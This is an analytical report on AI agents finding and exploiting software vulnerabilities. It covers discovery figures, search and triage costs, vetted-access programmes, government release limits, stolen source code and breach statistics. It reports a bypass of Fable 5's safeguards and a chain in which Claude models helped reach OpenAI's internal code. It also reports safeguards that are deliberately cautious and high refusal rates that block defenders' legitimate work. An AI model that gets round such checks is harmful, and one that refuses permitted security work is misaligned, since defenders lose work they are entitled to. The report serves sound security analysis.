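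The largest discovery figures come from Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. These figures cover two separate efforts, which news reports sometimes combine.

In its May 2026 update, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software after a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of these vulnerabilities, and considered the rate of false positives better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The total of 10,000 is best read as a sum of company reports, because Anthropic doesn't explain in the update how each partner confirmed its findings or rated their severity, and outsiders can't check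 most of the code.

The other effort is Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, for which much more detail is public. Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By the time of the update, people had carefully assessed 1,752 of these. Six independent security firms did most of this work, and Anthropic did the rest. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. Nearly a third of the real ones were therefore less serious than the model had estimated.

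The 90.6% rate is a good result for code that experts had often studied for years, but it covers only 28% of the candidates in the top two severity classes and none of the 16,817 that the model rated lower. From the same sample, Anthropic projected that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 confirmed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. That projection holds only if the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones. If reviewers started with the clearest or best-documented reports, the 90.6% would overstate the rate for the rest.

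### What outsiders made of the figures

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of vulnerabilities about five months into the project. Garrity writes for VulnCheck, a company that sells data for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first. By then the scan had produced 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of these, more than the 202 listed as fixed. Garrity took this as a reason to doubt the company's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings were real.

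The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they look. They make up 9% of the ledger, about what a precision of 91% would produce. They outnumber the repairs partly because rejecting a report usually takes less time than fixing a flaw, and more than 2,000 entries were still waiting for an outcome. But a ledger of findings that people had already checked should have a lower error rate. Some of the withdrawn entries may have come from reports that Anthropic sent unchecked at maintainers' request, or Anthropic may have withdrawn them for reasons other than error. Eighteen findings in the ledger were real flaws that developers had repaired before Anthropic reported them.

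Garrity's figures on severity are more damaging. Of the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers rated, Claude gave 91.5% a high or critical rating, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but the independent firms also downgraded many of the ratings. The ledger doesn't include the detailed scores behind Claude's ratings, so outsiders can't tell where the two sides differ. If a company uses the ratings to decide what to repair first, an inflated one takes engineers away from more urgent flaws, as a false positive would.

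Results vary widely between projects. Mythos Preview produced five findings for curl, a data-transfer program used almost everywhere, but only one proved to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, whereas Garrity counts three false positives and one non-security bug. In *Myths in R2Land*, the maintainer of radare2, a reverse-engineering toolkit of more than a million lines, describes receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner in one night, testing every one and finding no false positives (pancake, 2026). Each report included a way to reproduce the problem and a crash log.

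The difference in numbers probably has more to do with the code than with the agent. Security researchers had examined curl exceptionally closely, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. One person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and although it had also been through static analysis, fuzzing and an earlier round of AI-assisted repairs, it evidently still had many flaws. Most companies' internal code has had much less scrutiny than curl.

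Epoch AI's June 2026 assessment addresses another doubt, whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models. It separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it. On exploit development, a combined index of about 15 benchmarks put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. On finding flaws in source code, the best models already had nearly the maximum score on every available benchmark.

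The institute therefore examined the public vulnerability records of 21 organisations. Entries of high or critical severity were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This increase coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with up to $100 million in credits for using it. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. This only partly supports the argument, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lay in fewer false positives and better judgments of severity.

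Later evidence goes against parts of that conclusion. The maintainers' ratings in the ledger suggest that agents are still weak at judging severity. But in Anthropic's experiment with coordinating agents, Mythos Preview found more than six times as many vulnerabilities as Opus 4.8, which suggests that the models differ in their ability to find flaws. The radare2 case is consistent with this, because pancake had already fixed everything that OpenAI's security program had found earlier in the year.

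### Flaws that cause no crash

Many of the figures above depend on crashes. CyberGym scores only crashes, and Anthropic limited much of an earlier search of open-source code to memory errors because crashes made them easy to confirm. Logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules but keeps running, are harder to measure. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports an attempt to measure them. An oracle here is an automatic way of telling that a bug has occurred, such as a crash detector.

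The researchers assembled 21 logic bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists nine from the database SQLite, eight from an image library and four from two compression tools. The model received the unrepaired code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers counted a bug as found if any input produced a different result in the repaired version. They gave each method three runs per bug.

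Of four methods tried with Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the same family, the simplest worked best. Given only the source code, an agent reviewing it freely found 11 of the 21 bugs. The model found eight when asked to argue informally that the code was correct, which can expose the places where the argument fails. Two more elaborate methods, in which the model helped a fuzzer or directed symbolic execution, found none. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs lead a program down which path.

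Results from free review also improved steadily from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The method and the bugs stayed the same while the model changed, which is close to the test that Epoch AI had found missing in June.

The bugs were public, so some of the models could have been trained on them. The researchers checked by asking each model about all 21 without showing it the code. This check can miss some contamination, because a model that can't describe a bug from memory may still recognise the code around it. A separate search provides cleaner evidence because it found previously undisclosed logic bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, a Linux component that checks small programs before they run in the kernel, and Caliptra, a design for security hardware.

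The benchmark doesn't measure false positives. A model could submit 999 useless inputs and still get credit for one that works, because the researchers had a repaired version of the code to compare against, which someone searching for new logic bugs wouldn't have.

Knowing the intended rule made the largest difference. When the researchers told Mythos 5 which rule each program was supposed to follow, it found 20 of the 21 bugs in free review and all 21 using the informal arguments. The model could evidently follow the code but had often failed to infer what the code was meant to do. Database and compression software has public documentation and widely understood purposes, but a company's unwritten rules are harder to guess, which adds to the advantage of an employee who can supply them.

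## What a search costs and who can run one

An agent that misses a flaw in one run may find it in another, so the cost of a search depends on how many runs it takes. Anthropic's search of the operating system OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, and Carlini and colleagues put the total cost at under $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the network, and the run that found it cost under $50.

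### Paying for the runs that fail

Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so anyone who wants such a flaw has to pay for the failed runs too. The campaign averaged less than $20 a run. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, searching until it turned up would cost about $20,000 on average. Someone who spent a fixed $20,000 on a thousand runs would still have about a 37% chance of missing it. The real odds are uncertain, since the agents concentrated on different files and a single success is weak evidence.

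The campaign's other runs produced several dozen more findings, so attributing its whole cost to one flaw overstates the cost per flaw. If there were 50 findings in all and every one was real, the search would have cost $400 per flaw. Anthropic's search of FFmpeg, a heavily tested video-processing library, took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and found several important flaws.

These totals appear to cover only the cost of running the model. Anthropic also hired security contractors to check reports before sending them to the software's maintainers.

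### Adding the cost of checking

A company that has to act on the results needs a figure that includes this checking:

cost per confirmed flaw = (search cost + findings × triage cost) ÷ (findings × share that are true)

The triage cost is the cost of having someone check one finding. Suppose, for illustration, that a search costs $20,000 and produces 50 findings, each finding takes $400 of an engineer's time to check, and half are real. The company spends $20,000 on the search and $20,000 on checking, and gets 25 real flaws at $1,600 each.

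The share of findings that are real can fall because fewer of the 50 findings are real flaws, or because the 25 real flaws come with more false findings. The cost per real flaw rises in both cases, but faster in the first.

| Share of findings that are true | Cost per flaw with 50 findings | Cost per flaw with 25 real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $889 | $1,244 |
| 50% | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 25% | $3,200 | $2,400 |
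| 10% | $8,000 | $4,800 |
| 5% | $16,000 | $8,800 |

At $400 per finding, checking costs $800 per real flaw when half the findings are true and $4,000 when a tenth are. The company would pay that even if the search were free. Cheaper models therefore save little money for a company whose engineers spend most of their time rejecting false findings.

The formula leaves out flaws the agent missed and counts a trivial flaw the same as a critical one, so an agent that reported only a few easy bugs could appear cost-effective.

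### Revelio's cheaper search

*REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the University of California, Berkeley, that cuts both the search cost and the number of false findings by splitting the work between two models. An inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the source files and lists possible memory errors. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tries to write inputs that trigger the most promising ones. Revelio reports a flaw only if a conventional checking tool detects the error when the input runs again in a fresh process.

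The researchers ran Revelio on seven open-source projects that fuzzers had tested continuously for five to eight years. It found 19 previously unknown flaws for about $300, or $16 each, and typically took about an hour per project. Maintainers fixed ten of them within about two weeks. Two were critical and five high by a standard severity score, but the researchers judged about half of the 19 to be low severity.

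Revelio cost about $42 to run on the largest project, which has 911,000 lines of code, and $51 on the smallest, which has 25,000. Size probably mattered little because most of the money went on checking suspected vulnerabilities, and Revelio limits how many it checks. The researchers haven't tested Revelio on very large codebases.

The $16 figure leaves out the time the researchers spent checking all 19 flaws by hand. They also set aside 16 crashes that were real bugs, but of a kind that rarely has security consequences. If checking each of these 35 results cost $400, the total would rise to about $750 per reported flaw.

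Hou and colleagues also compared Revelio with three general coding agents on 100 projects from the CyberGym benchmark, and pointed every tool to the file containing a known flaw. The last column below adds the assumed $400 for checking each reported flaw.

| Tool | Real flaws found | False reports | Search cost per real flaw | Cost per real flaw with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 175 | 0% | $9.10 | $409 |
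| Sorcar | 31 | 28% | $6.27 | $561 |
| Claude Code | 55 | 49% | $16.20 | $794 |
| Codex | 39 | 60% | $8.96 | $1,004 |

Sorcar and Codex had lower search costs per flaw than Revelio, but they found far fewer flaws and raised false alarms. The last column exaggerates Revelio's advantage, because a company could filter out many of the false alarms by automatically rerunning the agents' tests. In a smaller comparison on ten projects, Revelio's harness, the software around the model, cut Sonnet 4.6's cost per flaw from $16.74 with a simple instruction to $8.43.

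Revelio handles only memory errors in C and C++ programs that it can build and run. Flaws that cause no crash would cost more to check.

Learning how a product works is less of a gamble than looking for a rare flaw. The code that calculates a company's prices, for example, certainly exists, and the agent doesn't have to attack the program to confirm what it finds. Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that rate, reading a million-line product once, or about 10 million tokens, would cost $250 plus the cost of output. Agents reread code as they work, so the real bill could be several times higher, but an individual employee could still afford it.

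### Expertise and access to the code

Finding and exploiting flaws takes less expertise than it used to. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The model also turned a published Linux kernel flaw into an exploit in under a day for less than $2,000, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*.

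Judging the results still takes skill. A company that wrongly dismisses a finding remains exposed, so someone qualified has to look at each one. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can discard any finding whose test fails, so the triage cost in the formula is much lower for attackers than for defenders.

The source code of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and all of Revelio's targets is public. An outsider would first have to obtain a confidential product's code to search it in the same way. An employee with access to the repository already has the code and needs only a capable model.

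### Restricted release and vetted users

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports. Other organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

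Anthropic has since replaced this list of partners with an application process, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three levels since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Individuals have to show government identification. Red Team Access covers building exploits and carrying out authorised attacks on systems. It is open only to organisations that can show a record of such work, and each can have up to 75 users. Specialized Access covers testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

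OpenAI's Daybreak program has two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, for work such as finding vulnerabilities and reviewing code. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI has trained specifically for security research. Applicants must verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal statements about how they will use the models.

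Vetting makes misuse riskier for people who pass it, because the provider knows who they are, but it can't establish what they intend to do with a particular codebase. By default, Anthropic's program covers security work on the user's "own organization's code", and an employee of an approved company can meet that condition while searching for personal gain.

### How providers block requests

Providers also restrict users who haven't applied for special access. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that check for signs of misuse and can block a request. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, has safeguards that send some security requests to a different model. Anthropic told Axios that it had made these safeguards deliberately cautious, so they might also divert legitimate work.

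OpenAI compared these layers by giving its models requests for advanced work, such as developing exploit chains. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards in place and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer classifiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. For these requests, nearly all the blocking came from the model's own training. The test didn't measure how often the safeguards stop an ordinary code review.

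False alarms are common enough to affect defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates from the leading models. Hou and colleagues had to use an older Claude model for part of their comparison because of refusals and usage rules.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk. OpenAI warned that these checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

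### The same request from two people

A legitimate audit and an attack can begin with identical requests, which is a problem for any of these checks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user might want to fix the flaws or exploit them, and the code might not be theirs.

Suppose a security engineer at an online shop uploads the shop's payment code to an AI agent and asks for a review. A colleague who plans to sell any flaws it finds uploads the same files and makes the same request. The agent would do the same work for both, and it could not tell from the code which of them has the shop's permission. A copyright notice would not help, because it identifies the shop as the owner and both users work there.

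Asking the agent to prove that a flaw is real doesn't separate defenders from attackers. Hou and colleagues concluded that the line between defensive work, such as finding flaws, and offensive work, such as writing exploits, is blurry, though they had expected a clear one. Their reason was that an input that triggers a flaw helps a defender confirm it and also gives an attacker a start on an exploit. If a provider blocks the agent from producing such inputs, defenders go back to sorting real findings from false ones by hand.

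A provider can look for other evidence, such as the user's history or a later attempt to attack a live system. It can also require the customer to take responsibility. Companies that want Red Team Access for their own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The people who know whether the work is authorised then make the decision, but the provider largely has to trust them to follow the rule.

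These safeguards are even weaker at protecting trade secrets. Anthropic's customers can use its public models to review code without special approval. A question about how a company's fraud detection works doesn't involve an exploit, so a classifier designed to detect cyberattacks is unlikely to block it, no matter who asks.

### Government limits on releases

In 2026, the US government also began to influence who could use the strongest models. An executive order on 2 June told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary system for giving the government up to 30 days of early access to the most capable models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Participating developers can also work with the government to choose which trusted partners get early access, according to another law firm, A&O Shearman.

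Ten days later, the Commerce Department went much further, barring people who weren't US nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted model that Anthropic reserved for approved users. The ban included foreign employees of American companies (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within a day it suspended both models for everyone.

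The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same work and that defenders did it routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. If they were right, the order did more to disrupt defenders than to keep the ability from attackers.

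On 26 June the government let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. Also on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the federal government had vetted, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

Observers disagree about how much control the government now has. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only". A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Outsiders will find the dispute hard to settle because the administration reportedly completed its framework in August but hadn't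 published it by mid-October. At that point, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

The June ban matters to security teams regardless of who is right, because companies that relied on one of these models lost access to it within a day, through no fault of their own.

### Models that anyone can download

All these controls depend on a provider that can identify its users and refuse them service. They don't work on an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers.

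The Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) announced such a model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Zhipu at first limited the model to trusted partners and launched a service that uses it to scan code for flaws. Zhipu claimed to have used it to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), but the model did worse than Western models on some other security and coding tests.

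Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by late September GLM-5.3 was available without meaningful safeguards against misuse. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Zhipu, and has an interest in defending restricted release. But they also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had independently identified GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities.

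Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a head start of several months with a model that was good at building exploits. The head start was smaller for finding flaws, since Revelio needed only models already on sale. Providers' controls still matter for their newest models and for people who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves.

Defenders benefit from open-weight models too. A company can run one on its own servers and search its code cheaply without sending any of it to an AI provider. An employee who has copied the code can do the same at home or on rented machines, with no AI provider to block or record the requests. The company can still limit who is able to copy its code, though not who has the model.

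## What outsiders can do with leaked or stolen source code

An outsider who wants to attack a proprietary product without having its source code has to infer how the product works. For an online service, the outsider can send requests and study the replies, but this is slow, and the company can log the requests, limit their number or block the sender. If the product runs on customers' machines, the outsider can reverse-engineer the compiled program, which used to require rare skills.

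Stealing the source code removed these obstacles, but thieves still had to understand the code. A careful reviewer who covers 300 lines an hour would need about 20 months of full-time work to read a million lines. Thieves would start with the parts that handle logins or outside input, but they would still need experts who could navigate an unfamiliar product. The owner's engineers already knew the code and could repair the worst flaws in the meantime.

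### Mandiant's two-day search

Agents can cut much of that time. While investigating a theft of corporate repositories, Mandiant ran its agent pipeline, AVDH, on the stolen code and found more than 100 critical vulnerabilities in two days. The firm says all of them are true positives. It doesn't give the size of the repositories, the number of false findings or the number of people involved.

It's also unclear whether the two days include all the checking. Mandiant's consultants normally reproduce each finding with a real attack. If that took an hour per finding, 100 findings would take six people about two working days, so Mandiant either had a sizeable team or finished the checks later.

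The investigation shows that a search like this is feasible, but not that the thieves carried one out. Mandiant writes that attackers turn "machine-speed AI tools" on exposed source code, but gives no example. Its consultants had spent months tuning their pipeline and could ask the victim for design documents. Thieves may have neither advantage, but stolen repositories often contain design notes and build instructions, and thieves need only one exploitable flaw.

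Another case in Mandiant's account is closer to a real attack. Its consultants, simulating an attack on a client, ran the source code of the client's web application through AVDH. They quickly found a flaw that let them run their own commands remotely, which gave them their first foothold in the client's systems.

Thieves could build a tool similar to AVDH, which is internal and unavailable to them. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how a researcher built a search process on an open-source framework and used it to find new zero-days in widely used software. The researcher used Claude models already on sale and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, and concludes that the ability to find zero-days comes from the harness as well as from the most advanced models.

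A thief with a comparable tool could well finish searching the code before the owner noticed the theft. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, organisations that discovered an intrusion themselves in 2025 took about nine days, while those that learned of it from someone else took a median of 25 days. These figures cover every kind of intrusion Mandiant investigated, so thefts of source code may take more or less time to notice.

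### How code gets out

Source code can leak by accident as well as by theft. A packaging error at Anthropic released source code from its coding agent, Claude Code. Software companies distribute programs in packages, and if a package mistakenly includes a file meant only for developers, everyone who downloads the package gets that file. The company can withdraw the package but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The security firm Trellix, by contrast, lost control of source code through a breach.

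Employees also send code out. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) shows, using data from software that watches for confidential files leaving a company, that employees submitted source code to outside AI services more often than any other type of data. This is less serious than publication, but it puts the code on another company's servers, so the owner no longer decides alone who can read it.

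In the best-documented recent case, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code in June 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*). The Wall Street Journal made the episode public on 18 September. Its sources described the repository's contents as "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets".

The researchers started with OpenAI's user forum, which runs on the open-source program Discourse. Discourse processes uploaded pictures with the open-source tool libheif, which had a memory flaw. Libheif's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse hadn't adopted the fix. On 23 June the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to develop an exploit that worked on their own copy of Discourse. The exploit failed on OpenAI's forum because of a standard protection that randomises where a program keeps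 its data in memory.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and it quickly found a way past the protection. Once inside the forum, the researchers found a misconfiguration in the login system, which also controlled employees' access to sensitive internal systems. They took over an employee account with access to the internal repositories. OpenAI issued a fix within 14 hours of their report.

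In this case, AI helped outsiders reach confidential code, while Mandiant's case concerned what happens after they have it. Keeping its own code secret did not protect OpenAI from this attack, because the flaw was in software that anyone can read. The researchers could practise the attack on their own copy of that software, where OpenAI could not see them. Many companies also keep confidential code behind software whose source is public.

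The comparison between the two Claude models is striking, but it rests on a single case in which specialists used them. The underlying causes were also familiar: a missing update, and a login system that connected a public forum to internal systems.

### Programs without their source code

Even if a company never leaks its source code, it may still give every customer a compiled copy of the program. In 2026, hobbyists used AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from compiled copies, work that had previously taken volunteers years.

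This task suits agents because the result is easy to check. An agent can write source code for one part of a game, compile it and compare the compiled code with the original. If the two differ, it can revise the source code and try again. An exact match shows that the new code does the same thing as the original. The new code lacks the original programmers' comments, so the hobbyists still have less than a thief who copies the original files.

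An attacker usually needs to understand only a small part of a program, and the vendor's security updates can reveal which part. Anyone can compare the program before and after an update to see roughly where the flaw was, and customers who haven't installed the update remain vulnerable.

Anthropic tested whether AI models could exploit newly disclosed flaws in Firefox, whose source code is public, and in the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft keeps private. The flaws became public after the models' training data ended, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Mythos Preview produced its first demonstration of a Windows flaw within 31 minutes and crashed the system with 18 of the 21 flaws it tried. It built eight exploits for Windows, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. For Firefox, it built eight working exploits from 18 updates.

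Keeping the Windows source code private therefore didn't stop the model, though it may have slowed it down. The similar counts are weak evidence of how much, because Windows and Firefox differ in many other ways. A fair test would give the same agent the same product with and without its source code. Windows is also easier to study than many compiled programs, because Microsoft publishes the names of many of its internal functions to help other developers find bugs.

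The Windows exploits cost about $15,700 in model use, or roughly $2,000 each. The search would be harder and probably more expensive for an attacker who had no update to guide it.

Secrecy still protects online services better, but outsiders can copy some products by using them. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns of "distillation attacks", which extract the proprietary logic of a machine-learning model. Typically, the attacker sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This works less well for a program whose replies reveal little about its valuable steps, such as one that decides overnight which customers to investigate for fraud.

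### What "minus seven days" measures

If agents make flaws much easier to find and exploit, signs of this should eventually appear in records of real attacks. The most alarming figure in those records is Mandiant's estimate of the mean time to exploit, which was minus seven days for 2025.

Analysts calculate this kind of figure from vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. For each one, they count the days from the release of the vendor's fix, or patch, to the first known attack, so the number is negative if the attack came first. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* puts it at 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and five days in 2023.

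The latest figure is a mean, so it can't by itself establish Kutscher's conclusion that attackers "routinely" exploit flaws before a patch exists. If attackers exploited one flaw 61 days before its patch and two others 20 days after theirs, the mean would be minus seven days, even though the patch came first in two of the three cases.

Other data give Kutscher's reading more support. Mandiant studied 138 exploited vulnerabilities that became public in 2023, and attackers had used 97 of them (70%) before a patch was available. The three vulnerabilities Mandiant encountered most often in its 2025 investigations were also zero-days.

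The figure covers only flaws that attackers use. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity with confirmed exploitation in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 but only 0.8% of those disclosed. So when a company finds a serious flaw in its own product, the figure doesn't show that attackers have probably been using it for a week.

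The dates of first attacks are also uncertain. According to an older Google Cloud analysis, they often stay private, and some attacks probably happened before anyone detected them. If those attacks had been detected earlier, the mean would be further below zero.

AI can't explain most of the fall, because the mean had dropped to five days by 2023, before agents could find and exploit serious flaws on their own. Faster work on published patches, such as Mythos Preview's on Windows, could bring the delay after a patch close to zero. It couldn't make the mean negative by itself, because that requires attackers who know of flaws before the vendor has fixed them.

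The three most exploited vulnerabilities of 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, all commercial products whose makers don't publish the source code. Keeping source code secret was therefore already an unreliable defence in the year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### How attackers got in

Breach reports are less alarming than the time-to-exploit figure. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 32% of the cases where it could identify the route. Voice phishing, in which a caller tricks someone into giving access, accounted for 11%, and email phishing for 6%. Exploits had been the most common route for six years in a row. In its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures" and doesn't consider 2025 "the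 year where breaches were the direct result of AI".

Verizon studied a much larger set of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. It found that 31% began with an exploited vulnerability and 13% with stolen or misused credentials. A year earlier, the figures were 20% and 22%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. People played some part in 62% of breaches, for example by falling for a deceptive message.

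Verizon's press statement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), applies the 31% to all breaches. But the underlying chart covers only known routes of entry and leaves out breaches caused by mistakes or by people misusing their own access, so it would not include an employee who copies a codebase before leaving.

Microsoft's data show a similar pattern. In its 2025 report, phishing and similar deception accounted for 28% of breaches and unpatched web systems for 18%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes at least 52% of attacks with a known motive to extortion or ransomware, and 4% to espionage alone. Few recorded attackers therefore seem to want only information, although extortionists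 also steal files, which can include source code.

Checkmarx's *Fears of Advanced AI Attacks Haven’t Materialized, but There’s Still a Threat* (2026) concludes from the three companies' data that AI has made attackers faster but that familiar causes still dominate. Checkmarx sells code-scanning tools, but the companies' reports support this conclusion for the period they cover.

Verizon also found that the median attacker used AI, or researched using it, for 15 known techniques. Most AI-assisted malware did what existing malware already did, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Some of Verizon's results come from Anthropic, whose investigators had spent a year studying how attackers misuse AI (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). An investigation like Anthropic's would probably miss a thief who ran an open-weight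 model on stolen code.

Mandiant found one case of attackers using AI to search a victim's files. Malware called QUIETVAULT checked whether an infected machine had an AI command-line tool and, if so, used it to look for configuration files and steal access tokens for GitHub, where many companies keep their code. Searching for credentials is far simpler than analysing a whole product.

The breach data are less reassuring because both Mandiant's and Verizon's figures end in late 2025, months before Mythos Preview. Verizon concluded that AI was mostly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026), but added that this assessment might already be obsolete (Devdiscourse, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*).

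The reports also record how an attacker got in, but investigators can rarely tell how the attacker found the flaw. If thieves ran an agent on stolen code and used what it found, the breach would probably be counted among ordinary exploited vulnerabilities, the largest ordinary category, with no sign of the agent's role. Verizon suggested that the category's rise from 20% to 31% might reflect attackers' use of AI. Slower repairs could also have contributed, since organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before.

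More recent assessments disagree more about attackers' skill than their speed. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that attackers already use AI to move faster than modern defences can handle (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*). Microsoft's October 2026 report says that AI is speeding up attacks and making advanced techniques easier (Geller, 2026, *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*). In November, however, Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint saw many mistakes by attackers who relied on AI and little evidence of greater sophistication (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*).

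Thieves who have a company's source code may be able to do damage simply by finding a flaw before the company fixes it. Organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to finish fixing a vulnerability on CISA's list, up from 32 a year earlier. The organisations already knew about these flaws, which were mostly in other companies' products and had a patch available. After a theft, the owner has to find the flaws in its own code and write the fixes itself, while the thieves may need only a few days to find one they can exploit.

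## Passwords and keys left in code

A working password left in a company's code can give an employee, or an agent using the employee's account, access that the employee was not granted. In the invented online shop, a developer might be allowed to read the code but not the customer records. If a colleague left the database password in a file, the developer can open the records anyway.

### How credentials get into code and stay there

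A program has to log in to the other systems it uses, such as a database or a payment service. The quickest way to set this up is to type the password or key into the code, and programmers who plan to move it later often forget. Others put it in a configuration file, which holds the program's settings, and then save that file in the repository with the code.

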